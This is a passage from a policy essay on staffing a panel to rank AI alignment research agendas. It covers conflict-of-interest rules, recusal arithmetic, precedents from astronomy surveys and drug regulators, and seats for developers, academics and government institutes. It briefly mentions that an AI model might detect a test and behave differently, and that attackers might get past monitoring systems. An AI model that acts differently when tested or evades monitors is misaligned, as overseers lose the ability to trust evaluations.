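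Some ties are too slight to justify restricting a member. STScI disregards membership of the same large consortium, but it counts actively co-writing three papers with an applicant in three years as a conflict. The NRAO considers collaborations from the past five years and can disregard distant ones. Alignment papers sometimes have dozens of authors, so a test of active collaboration would suit the field better than a count of shared papers.

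Organisers should settle all this before anyone scores, because correcting the result later can cause delays. In March 2024 the European Medicines Agency annulled its neurology experts' advice on the Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, days after they had met. Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* (2024) reports that the agency acted because of a new court ruling on conflicts of interest, and that this delayed the drug's approval process.

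### Why recusal can leave the ranking unchanged

Suppose six panel members each give agendas A, B and C a score out of ten, and two of the members have a direct stake in A. Those two each give A 9, B 3 and C 5. The other four each give A 6, B 7 and C 5.

| Scores counted | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | A |
| All except the two members' scores for A | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 | A |
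| Only the other four members' scores | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | B |

Recusing the two members with a stake in A from scoring it lowers A's average by a point, but A stays first because the 3s they gave B still lower B's average. The other four members all prefer B. B comes first only if the panel also ignores the two members' scores for the other agendas.

The effect is the same whether the two members score B low tactically or because, after years of working on A, they honestly think B is a dead end. They make up a third of the scorers and score B 4 points lower than the others do, so they lower its average by a third of 4 points, or about 1.3. That is more than B's one-point lead over A among the other four members.

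An astronomer can do little for her own proposal by marking down one of a hundred others, but a member of a panel comparing six agendas could decide which comes first by marking down the main rival to her own.

A Hubble panellist who has a conflict over a proposal also leaves when the others compare it with another during the ranking, which partly solves the problem. An alignment panel could copy this by counting a member's scores only in comparisons between agendas in which she has no stake. In the example, the four other members would put B above A and A above C, and all six would put B above C, giving a clear order of B, A, C.

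But different people would then decide different comparisons, and their decisions could contradict one another. If the two members had given B a 1 and C a 6, the average of all six scores would put C above B, 5.3 to 5.0. B would then beat A, A would beat C, and C would beat B, so the panel would have no ranking. The contract rule avoids this by removing a person from the whole competition, but an alignment panel that applied it could run out of members.

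### Too many stakes, too few scorers

Suppose the panel of 18 has six developer employees who work on interpretability and two academic specialists in each of the six agendas, all of whom hope to apply for funding. If everyone with a direct stake in interpretability steps aside, ten people remain to score it, none of them specialists in it. If the panel excludes anyone with a stake in any agenda from the whole ranking, nobody remains.

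Recusal by agenda is hardest to apply to developers' employees because their employers may work on nearly every agenda. The engineer in the stake table could score only alignment theory and multi-agent safety, probably the two she knows least about. Under the European Medicines Agency's former policy, a consultant who advised a company on one medicine had to step aside only for that medicine, but a consultant who gave general advice or advised on several medicines could not join an expert group at all. By the same reasoning, recusal by agenda suits a professor with a grant for one project much better than an employee with shares in the whole company.

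The Public Health Service lets its agencies treat parts of a large organisation as separate employers if those parts are independent enough. This could help a professor whose university has another AI laboratory in a different department. The same treatment would be hard to justify for two teams at Anthropic whose members own shares in the company.

Agendas also overlap. Interpretability researchers and evaluators both try to find out whether a model is hiding an ability, so a member barred from scoring interpretability could still help it by marking down evaluations. STScI considers two telescope proposals close competitors if reviewers would be unlikely to approve both, even if both ranked highly. However, it wants these conflicts to be narrow enough that nobody is barred from considering a whole sub-category of proposals. An alignment agenda is itself a whole sub-category, so the same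 test could exclude members from much of the panel's work.

Drug regulators have had trouble defining rivals too. The European Medicines Agency's former policy restricted experts with ties to a rival medicine only if there were one or two such rivals, on the theory that an expert's interest is weaker when there are many. Even then, the restriction covered only people in roles such as chair or lead assessor. The maker of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, argued in court that two of the experts who reviewed it were not impartial. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a lower court's interpretation of the agency's policy was incompatible with objective impartiality.

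According to Lexis+, a legal information service, the judgment means that consulting or trial work for a company can compromise an expert's impartiality towards a potential rival, even without proof of actual bias. Lexis+ predicts difficulties with rare diseases, where most of the few qualified experts also work for industry. The European Medicines Agency said the court's rulings required it to change its approach, and its revised policy took effect in May 2025. BioMed Alliance's *Medical societies call on EMA to maintain balanced approach to managing conflicts* (2024), a response from 35 medical and research societies, had warned that the draft policy could exclude experts.

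The ruling would not bind a charity's research panel, but alignment is short of experts, just as rare diseases are. And six agendas that share £27 million compete more directly than six medicines in a crowded market.

### Separating the questions from the funding choices

If the people who know an agenda best nearly always have a stake in it, the panel can divide the work. Decadal surveys already have specialists assess projects and a broader committee rank them. According to the National Academies, the 2010 astronomy survey was the first to set up panels solely to identify scientific priorities. Five of these panels drew up unranked questions and then disbanded. Four other panels ranked the telescopes and programmes that might answer them. The National Research Council's *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (2010) says that the four ranking panels also heard from each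 project's proponents and used independent assessments of cost and technical readiness.

An alignment panel could begin with a question such as "How can a developer tell that a model is hiding an ability?" Company researchers could help write it, because both interpretability and evaluations might provide an answer. A ranking committee whose members had no direct stake would then judge which agenda was more likely to succeed. The committee would also have to watch for questions that only one agenda could answer. A panel that asked what individual parts of a large model represent, for example, would already have chosen interpretability.

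Astronomers faced this problem in 2009. *Astro 2010 Townhall Meeting* (Casertano, Koekemoer and colleagues, 2009) records a public discussion in Baltimore between panel members and other astronomers. David Spergel, who sat on a science panel, said the white papers tended to be "mission driven". Jason Kalirai, an astronomer at STScI, pointed out that teams already working on future telescopes had written some of the papers. Dividing the panels did not stop those teams from shaping the evidence.

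The discussion also showed why a clean division is difficult. Neill Reid, who sat on one of the ranking panels, urged the science panels to ignore feasibility entirely. Jeffrey Linsky of the University of Colorado thought they should consider it, noting that impracticality had kept the search for life elsewhere from ranking near the top in earlier decades. A similar dispute could arise over alignment theory, because its questions may be the most fundamental, but a funder with a two-year budget also needs to know whether anyone can make progress on them.

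The National Academies later rejected a more complete separation. NASA officials had suggested that a survey first publish its ranking of scientific goals, then consult the agency before ranking missions. The academies' 2015 review concluded that ranking science apart from the means of doing it would "derail" the process. This suggests that an alignment panel should publish its questions and funding priorities together, though it is not an argument against two sets of panels within one survey. The panel should also work faster than a decadal survey, which takes 18 to 24 months.

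The ranking committee can still hear from people with stakes. In *Prioritizing Science*, Bahcall describes the survey he chaired for the 1990s, in which the chairs of specialist panels argued for their projects before the final ballot and joined the discussion of everyone else's. The 15 members of the main committee then settled the recommendations in a closed session. Bahcall had expected hard bargaining but found agreement easy, which he attributed to judging projects on science alone.

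The survey's committee members asked Bahcall, the chair, to draft a ranked list the night before the final vote, and they adjusted it by going round the table. This saved time but gave the chair unusual influence over the result. An alignment panel could instead use the averages from a secret ballot as its first draft.

### Scoring rules and published results

Fixed criteria make it harder to mark down a rival without a reason. The panel could score importance and tractability separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and define each point on the scale in advance. If a tractability score of 3 meant that researchers were unlikely to make measurable progress within two years, the two members in the example would have to defend that claim to four colleagues who disagreed. The two might persuade their colleagues, particularly if they knew of a failed experiment. Criteria can't eliminate bias,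 but they give the other members a specific claim to challenge.

The panel could also replace the average with the median, the middle score when the scores are ranked. In the example, the medians of all six members' scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, so B comes first without anyone being recused. This works because the two members with a stake in A are a minority and the other four agree. If three of the six had a stake in A and scored like the original two, the medians would be 7.5 for A and 5 for both B and C, and A would win again. Medians on a five-point scale would also produce many ties.

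If the panel published its ranking both with and without members who have stakes, readers could see whether those members changed the result. In the example, A leads by 7.0 to 5.7 when everyone scores but trails B by 6.0 to 7.0 among members with no stake in A.

The calculation is harder when members have stakes in different agendas. Six agendas make 15 pairs. For each pair, the panel could publish the average scores from members with no stake in either agenda, if enough of them remained to hide individual scores. But recalculating the averages cannot remove the effect of what members said in discussion. If a member with a stake in one agenda persuaded a colleague with no stake to lower her score for a rival agenda, the panel would still count her score as disinterested.

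The National Academies say a survey needs an understandable method to be credible, because researchers need to see how their field's priorities were set. They recommend publishing the specialist panels' reports and, in some cases, listing the projects that were not selected and explaining why. They also advise judging the largest missions on merit rather than advocacy or inertia. An alignment panel could do all of this with little effort and include its stake table as an appendix.

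### Who chooses the people who rank

Dividing the work gives more power to whoever appoints the ranking committee, and astronomers have long complained about how those appointments are made. Hogg and Schiminovich (2019), in *A better consensus*, object that the academies choose chairs and members in private. Outsiders can nominate people but cannot compare the nominations with the final membership. They add that panel chairs must in practice be members of the National Academy of Sciences, which has rejected excellent astronomers. SpaceNews reported that the academies received more than 450 nominations for the 20 places on the Astro2020 steering committee, so the selectors had wide discretion.

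Hogg and Schiminovich also oppose confidentiality agreements. In 2009 Hogg refused to sign one that permanently barred him from discussing closed sessions, and the academies did not let him serve. Permanent secrecy would be a particular problem for recusal, because outsiders could not learn whether a member had stayed out of a decision. An agreement that expired when the report came out would protect the deliberations and still let members describe them later.

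The choice of members can also affect what evidence a committee collects. Norman, Brandt and colleagues (2019), in *Providing a Timely Review of Input Demographics to Advisory Committees*, describe a 2015 academies committee on American telescopes that had no member from a small teaching university apart from its chair. It asked for white papers by early October, when lecturers at those universities were busiest. Norman and colleagues want committees to collect data on who submits evidence and review it before finishing their reports. An alignment panel that did this might discover, while there was still time to ask others, that most of its evidence on AI control came from two companies.

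Generalists may also favour what they already know. At the Baltimore meeting, Ed Shaya of the University of Maryland worried that most astronomers had trained on images and spectra and would therefore neglect unfamiliar kinds of observation. A ranking committee of machine-learning professors could neglect alignment theory for the same reason.

Defenders of the surveys point to the unity they have produced. Mark Sykes, who runs the Planetary Science Institute, told Congress in 2019 that without them politics would constrain the field more than science does, though he also supported letting the public comment on draft reports. Bahcall spent months asking hundreds of astronomers whose judgment they trusted, and he thought his committee's most important asset was the respect it commanded. He destroyed his notes afterwards because the conversations were confidential. People might have been less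 frank about their colleagues in an open process, but nobody can now check how he weighed what they told him.

The surveys' record is good evidence of their influence, but not of wise choices. Pan and Trimble (2023), in *An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys*, traced 129 requests from the first six surveys. Within 15 years, 45 were operating with mostly federal money, while 38 never happened or probably never will. They note that nobody can compare the telescopes astronomers got with those a different list would have produced. A project also doesn't need a high rank to be built. According to Hogg and Schiminovich, the project that became the Hubble telescope was only ninth among the recommendations in the survey for the 1970s.

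Hogg and Schiminovich suggest electing some members and letting astronomers vote on whether to approve the final report. Elections would be risky in alignment, where developers may employ 15 to 40 per cent of full-time technical safety researchers and a large company's staff could vote together. A vote on the finished report would be less risky because the company could not use it to choose the committee. If the organisers published the results by type of employer, funders could also see how many researchers outside the companies supported the ranking.

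## Can academic and government researchers fill the seats instead?

Academic and government researchers can fill most of the seats. A panel of 18 could probably manage with two members who work for developers and 16 from elsewhere, as long as the companies also supply evidence. But professors, government scientists and charity researchers have their own interests in the ranking, and many of them rely on developers for access to models.

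### University researchers

Researchers outside companies broaden the range of research approaches represented on a panel. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist, he thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a developer. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026) he calls this "a bad take". He still thinks companies are the easiest place for work that needs the largest training runs or full access to the newest models. But he argues that their safety teams, partly through groupthink, stick to a fairly narrow set of strategies that may not be enough. Irving is about to start a non-profit alignment organisation, so he has a reason to praise independent research, but he also has first-hand knowledge of DeepMind.

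Professors mostly lack deep access to frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that outsiders can often only send a model prompts and read its answers, and that anything more is at the developer's discretion. Developers have a security reason to limit access. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), someone who can see a model's internal activity may be able to reconstruct parts of the model, although developers can reduce the risk by keeping it on their own servers or having researchers work on site. A shortage of computing power is easier to fix. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, reports that the foundation, a US government research funder, is opening a centre to give researchers more of it. The centre will help professors who study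 models anyone can download, but it won't give them access to unreleased ones.

Professors also want the grants. The Alignment Project's first round averaged about £450,000 per project, enough to support a small research group for a year or two. But even if Anthropic won the whole £27 million, the value of its employees' shares would hardly change. A professor can't spend a grant on herself, and an engineer there has a salary and a career to protect as well as shares, but the ranking could still easily matter more to the professor's working life.

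Conflict rules built around companies tend to miss researchers whose income depends on the work under review. The National Academies flagged two members of its committee on primate research for their involvement with companies that make alternatives to animal testing. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, it flagged none of the members who make a living from experiments on primates. The institute campaigns for animals, so it is not a neutral source. An alignment panel that asked only about company money would treat its members just as unevenly.

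Someone listed as an academic may also hold a company post. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Zico Kolter, who advises the Alignment Project, only as a professor, although he is also an OpenAI director. Organisers should ask candidates about all their current posts before counting them as academics.

### Government researchers

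The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest source of government members. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies who have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability.

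It is less clear how much staff at the UK AI Security Institute know about how these models are made. The institute says that working with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies describe their plans in general terms and withhold the details. The institute has no regulatory power and depends on the companies' cooperation, so one of its scientists might reasonably worry that ranking a developer's favourite agenda last would make it harder to get access to that developer's next model.

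The American counterpart has similar access but is in a much weaker position. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until this autumn, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST, the standards agency that houses it, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers let the centre test models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

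The centre has since stopped publishing its research. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports in June that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A CAISI scientist on an alignment panel could hardly share findings that her agency will not release, and other members might wonder whether she was giving her own opinion or the White House's. An academy would have good reason to hesitate before appointing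 her, even though her presence alone would not amount to government control of the panel, which section 1014 forbids.

Government researchers often come from developers. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a $900 billion valuation by May 2026. Few people would sell such a stake for a temporary seat on a panel.

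Governments can badly misjudge past work at a developer. In April 2026 the American centre, CAISI, lost its new director, Collin Burns, within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had once worked for Anthropic. Burns's successor resigned a few months later. A government that treats any past job at a developer as disqualifying will struggle to find people who understand the models.

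The British government made the opposite mistake with Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, a public research funder that also backs the Alignment Project. When he became Anthropic's head of international affairs in September 2026, he planned to remain chair. A government department had approved this on condition that he stepped back from any ARIA business where a conflict could arise. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation five days after joining Anthropic, after the head of a parliamentary committee called the overlap a clear conflict of interest. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly. An ordinary member might have been able to stay under the same arrangement, but a chair who takes a job at an AI developer should expect to leave.

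The British institute would also be an obvious sponsor for an alignment panel, since it runs the Alignment Project and its scientists mentor the researchers it funds. If it did sponsor the panel, the sponsor rule would exclude most of the institute's staff.

### Non-profit researchers

Some non-profits come closer to developers' unpublished work than any university does. METR and Apollo Research have both run pilot projects with deeper access to companies' models. Others have specialists in research agendas on which developers have published little. Redwood Research, for example, is known for its work on AI control.

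Their main weakness is that they depend on a few funders. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list that grant-seekers use, gives these figures for four of the largest.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
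| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

The list may count some money twice, because funders sometimes give through one another, but Coefficient Giving was clearly the dominant funder in 2025. An older forum post, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, said that AI safety groups often got 80 per cent of their money from a single donor. If that donor also sponsored the panel, a member might hesitate to rank the donor's favourite agenda low, and a rule about the sponsor's employees would not cover this.

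Grants from the OpenAI Foundation are a newer complication. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience programme, according to Manifund, a platform for charitable grants. A researcher with one of these grants would have a tie to a developer even though her employer and funder were both non-profits.

Indirect funding links to AI developers have already drawn criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a White House adviser and the staff he hired had ties to a non-profit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some called a conflict of interest. The National Academies would probably consider such a connection too remote to disqualify anyone. Organisers could answer most of the criticism in advance by publishing, for each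 member from a non-profit, the organisation's largest funder and the share of the budget it provides. They should also try to avoid choosing several members with the same main funder, though this may be impossible with Coefficient Giving.

### People from outside the field

Statisticians, security engineers and people who certify aircraft or nuclear plants have much less to gain from the ranking. Moy (2005), in *Political and Professional Considerations in the Appointment of Federal Advisory Committee Members*, gives another reason to include them. He quotes legal scholars who argue that people in the same scientific subspecialty develop similar biases, which leads to "tunnel vision". He also distinguishes questions that knowledge can settle from those that require discretion. How certain someone must be before acting on a danger is a policy question, on which a scientist used to the standards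 of academic journals has no special authority. Moy concludes that a fairly balanced committee might need members from outside the relevant disciplines.

Ranking alignment agendas takes a lot of judgment. Interpretability specialists can explain what their tools detect, but they have no particular expertise in weighing a small chance of catastrophe against a more likely but lesser harm. Outsiders also bring useful technical skills. A statistician could notice that an evaluation used too few trials to support its conclusion, and a security engineer would ask how an attacker might get past a monitoring system.

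Outsiders would need time to learn the field, and they might defer to whichever specialist spoke most confidently. Their experience could also mislead them because an AI model, unlike an aircraft, might detect a test and behave differently. Two or three days of teaching before the first meeting would help, preferably from specialists who disagree with one another. Organisers should still ask outsiders about their investments, because anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy Anthropic shares since November.

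### How developers can contribute without a vote

If developers' employees hold few seats, the panel needs other ways to learn what they know. It could invite white papers, as the decadal surveys do, but companies would choose the subjects and would probably write about their successes. Written questions are more useful. The panel could ask every developer which safety methods it had abandoned in the past two years and why, how often its monitoring systems raised false alarms, and which results it could not reproduce on larger models. Because every company would get the same questions, members could compare the answers. They could also publish the names of companies that declined to respond.

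Testimony lets panel members ask follow-up questions. An unpaid consultant can help for longer, for example by checking every passage about monitoring as the panel drafts it. A more limited role could follow the model of the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, which admits observers with relevant scientific credentials to the meetings where experts assess possible causes of cancer. Observers declare their jobs, consulting and research funding, and IARC publishes any relevant interests. They may join the discussion only if the chair invites them.

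IARC also uses "invited specialists", experts it needs despite their conflicts of interest. They contribute information but don't take part in the final evaluation. For its handbooks on cancer prevention, IARC did not let them chair the meeting or any subgroup. This role would suit a developer's engineer well, since she could correct mistakes during the meeting without scoring her own agenda.

### Confidential evidence at open meetings

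Section 1014 of the U.S. Code requires a panel that the National Academies run for an American agency to hold most of its evidence-gathering meetings in public. The Academies must also give the public any written material that outsiders present to the panel. If a developer sent the panel a candid account of a failed safeguard, its competitors and journalists would therefore normally be able to read it too.

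The exceptions come from the Freedom of Information Act, which lists the kinds of records that agencies may withhold. The two most relevant kinds here are trade secrets and other confidential business information, and classified national security information. The academy can keep a meeting or document private if it would disclose such material. A company's records of a failed monitoring system would probably qualify as confidential business information, but an engineer's opinion that interpretability is overrated probably would not.

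The academy decides whether an exception applies, so marking a document "confidential" doesn't guarantee that it will stay secret. The developer's lawyers will want a written decision before they send anything. The academy must still publish a brief summary of a closed meeting that lists the members present, the topics and the materials they received, but it can leave out anything covered by an exception. It can also publish a shortened report if the full one would reveal protected material. A shortened report would be awkward for an alignment panel, because researchers would have to accept a ranking without seeing all the reasons for it.

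Classified evidence is another problem. NIST says its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, so some of the centre's most important findings may be open only to people with security clearance. Many professors and nearly all foreign members would have to leave when the panel discussed those findings.

Section 1014 covers data gathered from people who are not the academy's "officials, agents, or employees". An unpaid consultant might count as an agent, in which case her conversations with the committee could be private. Staff could also interview a company and write their own summary for members. Organisers shouldn't rely heavily on either route, since an agency cannot use the panel's advice if the academy broke the rules. They could instead ask companies to prepare a public version of each confidential submission, stating at least which agenda it concerned and whether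 the result was good or bad.

A panel run by a charity or a foreign government can set its own rules. For example, it could promise to keep company evidence private for a year, which would protect an unreleased model without hiding the evidence permanently.

### Can witnesses replace members?

The main objection to relying on witnesses is that they disclose less than members do. A member can speak candidly in private to people she has come to know over several months. If a colleague says that a monitoring method works well, she can also reply that her company switched it off, whereas a witness who had already left would not hear the claim.

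The first part of the objection is weaker than it looks, because an employee who joins a panel is still bound by her duty of confidentiality, and the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals has given her a reason to be careful. A witness whose company has authorised a statement to the panel may be able to disclose more than a member would dare to say on her own authority. Errors in closed discussion are harder to solve, although the panel could list the factual claims it was relying on and send them to the relevant witnesses before it voted.

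Outside reviewers can catch mistakes the panel missed. Under the National Academies' review guidelines, reviewers receive the complete draft and the panel's instructions, and they judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, even if they would have reached different ones. The panel must consider every comment, and one or two independent experts then check how it responded. Nobody may release the report, even to the sponsor, until the review is finished. An engineer reviewing the draft could point out that it recommends a method her company tried and dropped.

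However, reviewers see the draft only after every member has approved it. They can correct a false statement about monitoring fairly easily, but changing the ranking of the agendas would reopen an agreement that took months to reach. They also can't correct a misunderstanding that influenced the ranking but doesn't appear in the text. Because the academies remove reviewers' names from their comments, members would not know that a criticism of AI control came from a company that might have to pay for it. An alignment panel could keep the names hidden but tell members which comments came from developers' staff.

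Witnesses and reviewers are therefore probably enough for most agendas. The exceptions are interpretability and scalable oversight on the largest models, where the case for appointing an insider is strongest.

### Time and pay

Members of National Academies committees serve without pay. A developer can easily let an engineer attend meetings on full salary, but a professor may have to find someone to teach her classes, and a self-employed safety engineer loses a day's income for every day of meetings. Unpaid service therefore favours developers' employees, whose numbers the panel is trying to limit.

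Government institutes have few people to spare. The British institute pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there. Some described the job as a "tour of duty". If a panel member from the institute joined a developer halfway through the panel's work, the organisers would need a replacement.

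Paying members who don't work for developers would solve part of the problem cheaply. At £600 a day for 25 days, 16 members would cost £240,000, less than 1 per cent of the illustrative sponsors' £27 million budget. The fee would not depend on the ranking, so it would give members no reason to favour one agenda. A shorter timetable would also help, particularly for non-profits with a handful of researchers.

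### A sample membership

The table shows one way to fill the 18 seats. Each of the six agendas has two specialists, and a third of the members come from outside the field.

| Source | Seats | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 6 | One specialist in each agenda |
| Non-profits | 3 | AI control, alignment theory and multi-agent safety |
| Government AI institute | 1 | Evaluations |
| Frontier developers | 2 | Interpretability and scalable oversight on the largest models |
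| Outside the field | 6 | Chair, statistician, security engineer, aviation or nuclear safety engineer, research funding specialist, social scientist |

Universities get the most specialist seats because they cover all six agendas, including those that companies have neglected. At least four of the six professors should have no developer grants or special access to models. The three non-profit members add a second opinion on agendas where company experience is scarce or can be obtained through testimony. At most one of them should work for an organization with a developer contract.

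One government seat is enough, because only a few institutes test unreleased models and the sponsor rule may exclude the best-known one. If the British institute sponsored the panel, the seat could go to a scientist from a similar body in another country or to an evaluator from METR.

The two panel members who work for developers should come from different companies, and each would still need a finding that their conflict of interest was unavoidable. If both raised their rating of an agenda by one point, the agenda's average rating would rise by 0.11, compared with 0.33 if six employees did so. Any company that would let its employee discuss only published work should lose the seat, which could go to a former employee with no remaining shares.

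If the outsiders have no ties to developers, this panel is much easier to fill. Even if the government scientist counts as tied because OpenAI helps fund her institute's grants, only six of the 18 members would have ties, which satisfies a one-third cap. Only six of the 12 members without ties would have to be alignment specialists, and the illustrative pool in the discussion of caps had ten.

The outsiders could also make the final ranking after hearing from everyone else. Six people new to the field might be too few for this, so professors could join them if they agreed not to apply for the first round of grants. If three professors agreed, nine people would decide the ranking, three of them specialists.
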